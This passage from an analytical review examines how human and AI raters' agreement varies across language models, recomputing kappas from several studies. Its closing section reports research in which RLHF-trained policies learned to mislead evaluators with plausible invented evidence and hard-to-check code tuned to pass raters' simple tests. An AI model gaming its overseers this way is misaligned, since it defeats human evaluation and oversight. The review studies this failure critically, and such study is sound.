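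| Krippendorff's alpha | French | Indonesian | Tetun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use of the word | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Informative | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.45 |
| Intelligible | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

Merx and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the Tetun sentences were more pronounced, so raters relied less on subtle judgement and had more to measure. The overall ratings of GPT-4o's examples support this, because they varied more in Tetun (standard deviation 1.18) than in French (0.47). Alpha for the overall rating was also highest in Tetun, at 0.53, compared with 0.14 in French and −0.09 in Indonesian. However, these three values match those for correct translation to three decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

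Each language had only two raters, so differences between the raters may explain the contrast in agreement between languages as much as the sentences do. One Indonesian rater gave an average score of 4.09 and the other 4.73, and a difference in strictness of that size lowers alpha whatever the quality of the outputs. But the same two models produced the sentences in all three languages. If the sentences do explain the contrast, no single level of agreement applies to a model, because its outputs vary more in quality on some prompts than on others.

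### How the choice of measure reverses the conclusion

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six language models on Persian idioms and proverbs. In a generation task, the model received a definition and had to supply the matching expression. In a translation task, it received an English idiom and had to find a Persian equivalent. The same two native speakers labelled every output, so their agreement can be compared from one model to another. They marked each output as correct, as a real expression with the wrong meaning, or as hallucinated (no such expression exists).

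In the generation task, the raters agreed on 94% of the outputs of Qwen3-235B, the weakest model, and on 91.5% of those of GPT-4.1, the strongest. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that raters agree more on models that hallucinate more, because native speakers easily recognise fabrications, whereas stronger models produce more borderline cases. But Qwen was the easiest model to judge only by raw agreement. By Cohen's kappa it was the hardest, with the lowest value of the six models (0.58), while GPT-4.1 had the highest (0.84).

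Label prevalence doesn't explain why Qwen has 94% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.58 on this task. Its outputs were about 70% hallucinated, 23% wrong in meaning and 7% correct. Two raters who used the labels at those rates would agree by chance on 54% of outputs, so 94% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.87, the highest of the six. A kappa of 0.58 would need chance agreement of 86%, and two raters who disagreed on only 6% of outputs can't both have used the labels at rates that far from those in the final labels. Unless the agreement figures cover a different set of outputs, either the 94% or the 0.58 is probably a mistake.

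The translation task provides a sounder example. There, the published kappas are all within about 0.05 of what the label shares imply. The table adds Gwet's AC1, worked out from the same label shares. (With three labels, its chance term is half of one minus the sum of the squared shares.)

| Model | Outputs hallucinated | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
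| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 91.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 88.1% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 89.1% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Qwen has the highest raw agreement and AC1 of the models but the lowest kappa. The low kappa raises doubts about whether the raters could pick out the few real idioms among its fabrications.

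However, that kappa is very imprecise. The percentages in the table correspond to 193 outputs per model, so the raters disagreed on eight of Qwen's. All but about a dozen of its translations were hallucinations, and kappa depends heavily on how the raters labelled those few. By the usual approximation, its standard error is about 0.14, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.87. This interval includes the kappa for GPT-4.1, so the data don't establish that the raters were worse at distinguishing Qwen's outputs.

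Another problem with the claim that raters agree more about weaker models is that it depends on Qwen alone. Gemma and DeepSeek-V3 also hallucinated in most of their translations, and raters agreed about them slightly less often than about GPT-4.1 and Claude. In the generation task, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest raw agreement of any model, at 83.5%. Raters may find nearly uniform failure easy to label, but they have more to disagree about when a model fails often and in varied ways.

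### Differences between models with the same raters

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, also report agreement for each model. They sent 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. For each language, two native speakers judged a sample of 120 responses from each model. The table gives the two raters' kappa on whether responses were harmful, and the share that were harmful after a third person resolved disagreements.

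| Model | English: harmful | English: kappa | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: kappa | Pidgin: harmful | Pidgin: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 0.98 | 25% | 0.98 | 48% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0.92 | 6% | 0.82 | 12% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 0.70 | 41% | 0.95 | 23% | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 0.86 | 31% | 0.86 | 31% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 0.87 | 11% | 0.83 | 46% | 0.75 |
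| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 0.70 | 1% | 0.66 | 28% | 0.86 |

The lowest kappa in the table, 0.66 for Qwen in Yoruba, is the least informative. Qwen hardly understood Yoruba, and only about one of its 120 responses was harmful. Two raters would have a kappa of 0.66 if they agreed that one response was harmful, disagreed on a second and agreed that the other 118 were not harmful. One disagreement was therefore enough to make these ratings look like the least reliable in the study.

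Prevalence can't explain the English results, though. Gemini and Qwen each gave harmful responses to 13% of the English requests, but the raters' kappa was 0.92 for Gemini and 0.70 for Qwen. The kappas and harmful shares imply that the English raters disagreed on roughly one of Aya's responses, two of Gemini's, eight of Qwen's and eleven of GPT-4o Mini's. The gap between one and eleven is larger than chance would normally produce, even between the extremes of six models.

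The same two models also had the lowest English kappas on the other questions. On whether a response was helpful, kappa was 0.64 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.65 for Qwen, compared with 0.98 for Gemini. On whether the model had understood the request, it was 0.70 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.66 for Qwen, compared with 0.91 for Aya. The raters, instructions and requests were the same for every model, so this is some of the clearest evidence that people can find one model's outputs harder to judge than another's. Anyanwu and colleagues don't investigate the cause. GPT-4o Mini and Qwen may have given more partial or evasive answers, or the raters may have been less careful when they scored those two models.

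The pattern didn't hold in the other languages. In Yoruba, GPT-4o Mini had the second-highest kappa on harmfulness, at 0.95. The Yoruba raters were different people, and GPT-4o Mini also behaved differently, refusing 47% of requests in English and only 1% in Yoruba. At most, then, these two English raters found its responses to these requests hard to judge, which isn't enough to conclude that people find the model hard to judge in general.

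(The raters agreed perfectly on refusals for every model and language, but that figure means little, because software had flagged the likely refusals before the raters confirmed them.)

### When a better model doesn't lower agreement

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a case where agreement rose when a weak model improved enough to match its competitor. Agreement should have fallen if it depended only on how close the two were. The researchers asked writers from leading creative writing programmes and several AI models to imitate well-known authors in short excerpts. Readers compared one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. In the first condition, the models worked from instructions and samples in the prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each author.

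| Fleiss' kappa | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers: writing quality | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Expert readers: stylistic fidelity | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General readers: writing quality | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| General readers: stylistic fidelity | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The expert readers were 28 people from the same writing programmes, and three of them judged each pair of excerpts. On writing quality, the odds ratio for the prompted models implies that the experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. After fine-tuning, they chose it 58% of the time. Their agreement rose even though their choices were, on average, much closer to an even split. Those win rates imply that raw agreement also rose, from about 77% to 84%, so the kappa paradox doesn't explain the increase.

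A fine-tuned model can win about half of its comparisons even when readers agree about nearly every pair, if its excerpts are sometimes clearly better than the human-written ones and sometimes clearly worse. Win rates can therefore be a poor guide to agreement. Another possibility is that fine-tuning removed something that readers disagreed about. The prompted models wrote in a recognisable, cliché-heavy style, which some experts may have minded more than others.

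Fine-tuning affected agreement on the two questions differently. Expert agreement on stylistic fidelity stayed around 0.55, even though preference for the AI excerpt rose from about 29% to 74%, a larger shift than on the other question. The typical gap between the excerpts may have been about as wide in both conditions, since experts clearly favoured the human excerpt before fine-tuning and the AI excerpt afterwards.

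The two conditions differ in more than fine-tuning. The prompted condition had 150 pairs covering 50 authors and pooled three models, while the fine-tuned condition had 90 pairs covering 30 living authors and used only GPT-4o. Those 90 pairs contained 30 different AI excerpts, each paired with three human-written ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for the kappas. The rise from 0.41 to 0.67 is probably too large to be sampling error alone, but the change of model and authors may account for part of it. The drop from 0.58 to 0.54 is too small to interpret.

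Agreement may also stay the same across models that differ considerably in quality. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset built from conversations by professional scriptwriters. Language models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 wrote the next turn of each conversation. Five people compared it with the scriptwriter's version for content and style, and judged whether it was a reasonable reply. The dataset has more than 150,000 labels, far more than the other recent studies.

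Subasic and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33 between human raters. Agreement was highest for two baselines included as checks, a random reply and a rephrased copy of the writer's own reply. Raters have little reason to hesitate over these, because the first belongs at the bottom of the scale and the second at the top. The researchers describe agreement as consistent across all the other models. Differences in quality among those models had no apparent effect on it, even though a version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers fine-tuned on similar conversations scored about 40% higher for content and style than the older models.

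This is the best evidence against a large general effect, but it has two limits. The paper describes the real models' kappas as consistent but doesn't give them in its discussion of agreement, so it's unclear whether they differed by 0.02 or 0.10. The raters also judged how closely a reply matched a particular human reply. An excellent answer that took a different approach could score poorly, so the models may have differed less in how hard they were to rate than they would have on a helpfulness scale.

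### How far to trust the differences

One weakness of most of these studies is that the raters often change along with the model, the language or the condition. Clark and colleagues had enough raters per condition to make this a minor worry, but Merx and colleagues did not. Even a fixed panel can change its standards over a long project. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between supervised-model summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and the labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This is useful evidence about what the labellers liked, but they could have become more or less careful without shifting the average.

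The second weakness is sample size. If raters agree on 80% of one model's outputs and 75% of another's, a researcher needs about 1,100 outputs from each model, each rated by two people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% with the same chance takes about 290 per model. Hosseini and colleagues had 193 outputs per model in the translation task, and Anyanwu and colleagues had 120 per model and language, so both studies could reliably detect only large differences. These studies report no confidence intervals for the kappas or alphas of individual models, and a ranking of six models by kappa can result from sampling error even if the true values are equal.

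The strongest evidence for a consistent pattern comes from comparisons, where people agree less when the two outputs are close in quality. Raw agreement can be about 15 percentage points higher, or kappa 0.3 higher, for the easiest pairs than for the hardest. When people rate single outputs, agreement doesn't consistently rise or fall with quality. It was higher for flawed outputs in the Tetun study but higher for well-behaved models in Meta's safety ratings, and for the Persian translations the direction depended on the agreement coefficient. With the same raters and instructions, kappa can differ by 0.2 or more between two models, but sometimes a handful of outputs accounts for the whole difference.

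Much less is known about how agreement changes as a single model is trained. The eight-point drop after reinforcement learning in the summarisation study is within its margin of error. Fine-tuning on novels raised expert agreement on one question and left it almost unchanged on another. These results are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change. Measuring the effect of policy drift directly would require the same panel of raters to judge a model at successive stages of training, which neither study did.

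## Do AI judges agree less about better outputs?

The largest study of this question found that AI judges agree less about the outputs of better language models. But the pattern has large exceptions, and it may arise because better models' outputs are more alike rather than because the judges do worse. AI judges are well suited to this question because the same panel can score many models on the same tasks, and few studies have had human raters do this.

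### Thirty-two models and three judges

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Tencent researchers Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had 32 language models respond to 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, ranging from fiction to technical reports. Three AI judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every response from 1 to 10 on five criteria. The researchers repeated the scoring at 11 sampling temperatures, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

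The models fall into three groups: base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions; instruct models, which have; and thinking models, which have also learned to reason at length before they answer. For each model, Song and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of judges over the 100 responses, then averaged the three correlations. The table gives these averages at temperature zero.

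| | Base | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Average score | 3.05 | 5.38 | 5.96 |
| Correlation between judges | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Across all 32 models, the judges tended to agree less about those with higher average scores (rank correlation −0.51, p = 0.003). The intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, was only 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model.

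The judges tended to agree less about better models, but two weak models were exceptions. Agreement was lowest for the weakest model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.60. It was also low (0.67) for the fifth-weakest, the base version of Qwen3 4B. Without these two models, the rank correlation between model quality and agreement would be −0.78. Among the thinking models, three account for the low average agreement: DeepSeek-R1, the largest Qwen3 model and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The other eight average 0.81, the same as the base models.

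Eight of the models appear as both a base and an instruct version, and four of those also have a thinking version. Song and colleagues don't compare these versions, but their full ranking lets us compare agreement across stages of training, with the same judges and tasks. Each cell gives the correlation between judges, with the average score in brackets.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
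| Qwen3 4B | 0.67 (3.3) | 0.82 (5.3) | 0.74 (5.8) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83 (4.3) | 0.80 (5.7) | 0.80 (6.3) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 (4.5) | 0.78 (6.0) | 0.79 (6.7) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.89 (3.9) | 0.78 (6.0) | 0.78 (6.6) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 (2.2) | 0.80 (4.4) | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.86 (3.0) | 0.72 (4.7) | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 (2.0) | 0.81 (4.4) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 (1.2) | 0.84 (3.6) | – |

Agreement fell from the base to the instruct version for six models and rose for the other two, the two weak exceptions. With 100 tasks, a change of less than about 0.1 could be chance for any single model, but six drops of up to 0.14 suggest a real effect. There is no such pattern from instruct to thinking. All six Qwen3 models with both versions (the four in the table and two larger ones) improved in quality, but agreement changed by less than 0.02 for four of them and fell by 0.08 and 0.09 for the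 smallest and the largest. Better outputs therefore don't always bring lower agreement, even within one model family.

### Ranking models and scoring single outputs

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically. At temperature zero, the rank correlation between two judges' orderings averaged 0.99. On single outputs, the correlation between judges averaged 0.72 across all temperatures. Averaging explains most of this gap, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. If a judge's independent errors are about one point on a single output, they shrink to about a tenth of a point in an average of 100 outputs, which is small compared with the range of the models' averages, from 1.2 to 7.8. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, also found that four AI judges ranked models in nearly the same order.

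The gap is also a little smaller than it looks. The 0.72 is for scores on individual criteria and includes the higher temperatures, at which judges are less consistent. Averaging the five criteria and counting only temperature zero raises the figure for single outputs to 0.78. Song and colleagues' warning about the gap is still sound, because reinforcement learning rewards single outputs. A developer who has checked only that a judge ranks models correctly doesn't know how noisy those rewards will be.

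### How much agreement comes from shared criteria?

Song and colleagues suspected that the judges agreed because they all rewarded surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. To test this, they made each judge write down relevant expert knowledge, list biases that might affect it and draw up its own criteria before scoring. They tried this on the two highest-scoring models, and agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the largest Qwen3 model. They infer that much of the original agreement was illusory and that the added knowledge removed it.

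Their next experiment offers another explanation for the drop. When each judge wrote its own criteria, agreement averaged about 0.24 over the two models. When all the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote the details themselves, it rose to about 0.62. Song and colleagues describe this increase as 62% of total agreement and call it an artefact of the shared format. But judges with different criteria are answering different questions. If one judge scores a horror story for dread and another for psychological ambiguity, a low correlation between them doesn't show that either was judging superficially before. Knowledge and separate criteria arrived together in the first experiment, so separate criteria may have caused much of the fall. (The two experiments also give different figures for what appears to be the same procedure,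 0.43 and 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.)

The results by subject better support the idea that knowledge matters. Agreement rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, where professionals share standards, and fell by 0.06 on literature. Random noise would not have raised agreement in any subject. However, every drop reported for a single subject is much smaller than the overall drop of 0.18 at the same temperature. Pooling subjects with different average scores could explain this mismatch, but the source of the overall drop remains unclear.

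*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested the effect of knowledge more directly, by having judges assess AI agents' use of software tools with and without the correct answers. The judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts with the answers and 92.6% without them. Kappa was also lower with the answers, at 0.42 compared with 0.56. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the higher agreement without answers to the prompt, which pushed the judges towards the same few verdicts.

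Song and colleagues' main example is a pitch to investors from a Chinese education company. With the standard criteria, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. According to the paper's introduction, the company sold private tutoring to schoolchildren, a business that China banned in 2021, and none of the judges detected the problem. After the knowledge step, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

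The account in the appendix is less dramatic. There, Claude and GPT-5.1 describe the company as a vocational education business and object that the pitch never discusses the 2021 policy and that its financial figures contradict each other. The original scores on individual criteria were between 7.3 and 8.7, so the judges had probably overlooked real faults, but the business was not necessarily illegal.

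Song and colleagues also report a preliminary test of how the choice of judgements affects training. They fitted two reward models to preferences over writing tasks, one using the standard judgements and the other using the knowledge-based ones. With the standard judgements, the quality of the trained model's outputs peaked at step 400 and then declined, but with the knowledge-based judgements it held up until step 1,200. The test used one small model and a subset of the tasks. The paper doesn't explain how they measured true quality, and they had no human ratings to check against. The result justifies running a larger experiment before preferring one kind of judge.

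### Shallow judging or similar outputs?

Song and colleagues explain the lower agreement about good models in the same way. They argue that every judge can see the obvious flaws in weak outputs, but that judges rely on surface features to score good ones, so their scores diverge. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument, because if the judges share the same superficial habits, relying on those habits should make them agree more, as it supposedly did with the pitch. An explanation that covers both high and low agreement is hard to test with agreement figures alone.

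A narrower spread in output quality would produce the same pattern even if the judges didn't change, because a correlation, like reliability, depends on the ratio of the spread to the noise. If the judges were equally noisy on all models, correlations of 0.81 for base models and 0.76 for thinking models would require the standard deviation of quality to be only 16% larger for base outputs than for thinking outputs. Even the gap between the base version of Qwen3 30B (0.89) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.62) would require a standard deviation only 2.3 times as large for the Qwen3 outputs.

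The paper doesn't report how much scores varied within each model, so its published figures can't settle the question. It plots the score distributions and describes those of thinking models as compressed, but the number it cites in support is a difference of about 1.5 points between the best and worst thinking models' averages. That number measures variation between models rather than within them, and it conflicts with the paper's own ranking, where the difference is 4.1 points. The standard deviations in the ranking tables don't measure variation within models either. In the quality ranking, they measure how much the judges' averages differ from one another, and in the agreement ranking, they measure how much the correlation differs between pairs of judges.

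Two other papers make it plausible that scores for better outputs have a narrower spread. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), AI judges scored translations and summaries that were either reference texts or real system outputs. Every judge gave the reference texts a higher average score, with a smaller standard deviation. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes scores so close to the maximum that they no longer separated newer models. On three public summarisation benchmarks, every model averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding hallucination.

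The weakest model in the Tencent study fits this explanation too. Its average score was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so most of its outputs must have scored near the bottom, leaving little variation for the judges to agree about. Song and colleagues suggest instead that its outputs were so incoherent that the judges disagreed about how to penalise them. Neither explanation obviously applies to Qwen3 4B, whose base version averaged 3.3. Agreement about Qwen3 4B differed widely between pairs of judges, so one judge may have scored it unusually.

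One published figure does suggest that the judges behaved differently with better outputs. The standard deviation of the judges' average scores was 0.63 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.42 for the second-best model, compared with 0.07 to 0.36 for the five weakest. In points, the judges differed more in strictness about the best outputs, which a narrower spread in the outputs' scores can't cause. This difference in strictness helps explain DeepSeek-R1's very low intraclass correlation, but not its low Pearson correlation, which ignores strictness. The judges may have differed less on the weakest models partly because scores near the bottom of the scale leave less room to differ.

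Judges may also narrow the spread of scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that AI judges scored the weakest fifth of a set of exam essays 62 points above the human scores, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this pattern would appear in any comparison of two noisy scores, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the judges compress the scale. If so, good outputs could differ in quality but receive similar scores.

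Summarisation researchers have had a similar argument about automatic metrics, which are formulas that score a summary by its similarity to one written by a person. In 2019, Maxime Peyrard concluded that such metrics disagree mainly about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis after dividing the scoring range into three bands of equal width. They found that the metrics disagreed wherever the summaries were close in quality, not only at the top of the range. On one dataset, the rank correlation between two of the metrics, BERTScore and MoverScore, was 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.30 in the bottom band, 0.40 in the middle band and 0.33 in the top band.

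Song and colleagues could apply the same test to their existing scores by grouping outputs from all 32 models into score bands of equal width and checking whether the judges still agree less in the higher bands. They could also report, for each model, the standard deviation of the scores and the average difference in points between two judges' scores for the same output, after correcting for how strict each judge is. If the difference between judges grows with quality, that would suggest noisier judges rather than more similar outputs. Until someone does this, a narrower spread of scores is the simpler explanation for most of the pattern, though noisier judging may also contribute.

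Other studies that split AI judges' agreement by model don't show a consistent decline. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), two judges labelled more than 570,000 outputs according to whether they contained explicit reasoning. Raw agreement ranged from 94.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 99.5% for GPT-5.4. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), two judges sorted political responses into pro, neutral and anti. They agreed on 73.0% of responses from seven open-weight models, but on 66.5% when three closed-source models were included, which implies about 51% agreement on the closed-source responses. Labels like these don't measure quality, and the judges may have agreed less on the closed-source models because those models gave more guarded answers, which are harder to label pro or anti.

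### Comparisons between two models

The evidence for an effect is older and more consistent when judges compare two outputs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), six models answered 80 sets of questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4's agreement with the human raters rose with the difference between the two models' win rates, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

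That curve leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. On the first question of each set, these exclusions removed over a third of the votes and raised GPT-4's overall agreement with people from 66% to 85%. Closely matched outputs produce the most ties, so the true contrast is probably greater than the curve shows.

When two models are very unequal, high agreement between evaluators doesn't prove that they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Two evaluators who never read the answers, but independently pick the stronger model 95% of the time, would agree on 90.5% of comparisons. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found this problem in mathematics. When only one of two answers was correct, AI judges picked it far more reliably if it came from the stronger model. When it came from the weaker model, their accuracy was often below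 20%.

A judge can be unreliable when both outputs come from the same model. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question twice and had AI judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Those judges are out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges contradicted themselves about 200% more often when the answers were closer in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge's repeated scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while competing responses differed by an average of 0.19 to 0.36 points.

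### Changing the judges instead of the model

Agreement also depends on who is judging, even when the outputs stay the same. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI judges rated how thoroughly it carried out each step of the legal reasoning, using the court's judgment as a guide. Krippendorff's alpha for thoroughness was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. For conciseness, it was 0.08 and 0.11, so the AI judges agreed more than the students only on thoroughness.

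The students' ratings were close together even though their alpha was 0.09. They gave mostly 4s and 5s, and 87% of their thoroughness ratings were within a point of each other. The AI judges used more of the scale, partly because they more often decided that a step was missing, which scored 0. A wider range of scores tends to raise alpha, and the same outputs can seem to vary more in quality to some evaluators than to others.

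Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were reliable but not valid, because each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. This is weaker evidence against the judges' validity because the students also disagreed with each other. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and the highest correlation we could expect between any judge and that average is about 0.48. The best judge reached about two-thirds of that maximum.

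AI judges and people also have difficulty with different outputs. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small open-weight judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They used a statistical model to predict ratings from each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, and measured a summary's difficulty by how far its actual ratings were from those predictions. The human and AI estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. When the comparison included only the larger judges and the three human experts, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09. The AI judges had more trouble with factual consistency, and people had more trouble with coherence. AI judges may therefore have no difficulty with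 a model whose outputs divide human raters, and vice versa.

How well an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people are rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that, on the same 1,600 summaries, one AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

Newer AI judges may agree more just because they have become more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 language models to pick the most important fifth of the sentences in 120 web documents. They compared the choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. They measured agreement as the share of chosen sentences that two readers or models had in common, minus the share expected from sentence position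 and length alone. Agreement was 0.040 for two readers and 0.093 for the median pair of models. Pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056, and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178.

The comparison favours the models because nobody had told the readers what to look for and the readers had not ranked their highlights. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe applied the same random selection to two leading models as to the readers, the models' lead over the readers halved. The newer models were also more often large and closed-source, so their age may not explain the increase. But every model chose from the same documents, so differences between texts can't explain it. If this year's judges agree more about a developer's new model than last year's judges did about its predecessor, the developer can't attribute the increase to the model until one panel has judged both.

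## Can a policy's style raise agreement and lower accuracy?

A policy's style can raise agreement between raters while lowering their accuracy, because raters who are convinced by the same wrong answers agree with each other. Experiments show that style can make raters much less accurate. But the main experiments didn't report agreement for each policy, so the combined effect is still a prediction from arithmetic and hasn't been measured.

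### How a shared error affects agreement

Suppose that each rater independently approves a wrong answer with probability $q$. Agreement then follows the same formula as for comparisons, but each rater is right only when rejecting the answer:

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad P(\text{right}) = 1 - q$$

When $q$ is 0.5, the raters agree half the time and each is right half the time. If a more polished style raises $q$ to 0.9, agreement rises from 50% to 82% and accuracy falls from 50% to 10%. Agreement would also be 82% if $q$ were 0.1 and each rater were right 90% of the time, so we can't tell good raters from misled ones by their agreement alone.

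Style can also lower both agreement and accuracy. For example, if it raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5, raters go from being mostly right to guessing. This is roughly what happened when raters tried to tell GPT-3's text from human writing.

Real evaluations mix right and wrong answers, so the choice of coefficient matters. In the table, half of the answers are wrong. In the first two columns, raters approve 90% of right answers. In the third, half of the answers are polished, and raters approve 95% of polished answers and 5% of clumsy ones, whether or not the answers are right.

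| | Raters approve 50% of wrong answers | Raters approve 90% of wrong answers | Raters judge by polish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Raw agreement | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

In the second column, every answer is equally convincing, so the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Kappa falls to zero even though raw agreement and AC1 rise. A low kappa can signal this problem, but it could also mean that bad outputs are rare. In the third column, the answers vary in polish and the raters respond to polish consistently, so every measure of agreement, including kappa, is high while accuracy is no better than chance.

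### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people judged a policy's outputs before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the policy's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The raters didn't know which policy had produced an output.

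The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, while the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated how the raters tested programs, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

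| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Rater error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate, but raters approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively. Raters judging the policy trained with the task-specific reward made more errors than random guessing would produce. The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

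Wen and colleagues didn't report whether raters agreed more after RLHF. Their only figure for agreement between people is a correlation of 0.63 on the programming task, which they didn't report separately for each policy. They calculated it to check that the training reward resembled human judgement.

Agreement also can't be calculated from the approval rates. If raters are equally strict and approve 65.1% of wrong answers, agreement could be anywhere from 55% (if every wrong answer is equally convincing) to 100% (if each one convinces either every rater or none). Before training, when they approved 41.0%, the range was 52% to 100%. Agreement could therefore have risen or fallen.

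Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the increase doesn't seem to come from a few gullible raters. Less effort doesn't seem to explain it either, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, the policies misled raters much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

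The raters' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before RLHF, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The corresponding program from before RLHF passed 58.3%, yet its faults were easier to locate. Raters who write the same few simple tests would tend to approve the same broken programs.

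### Was the training realistic?

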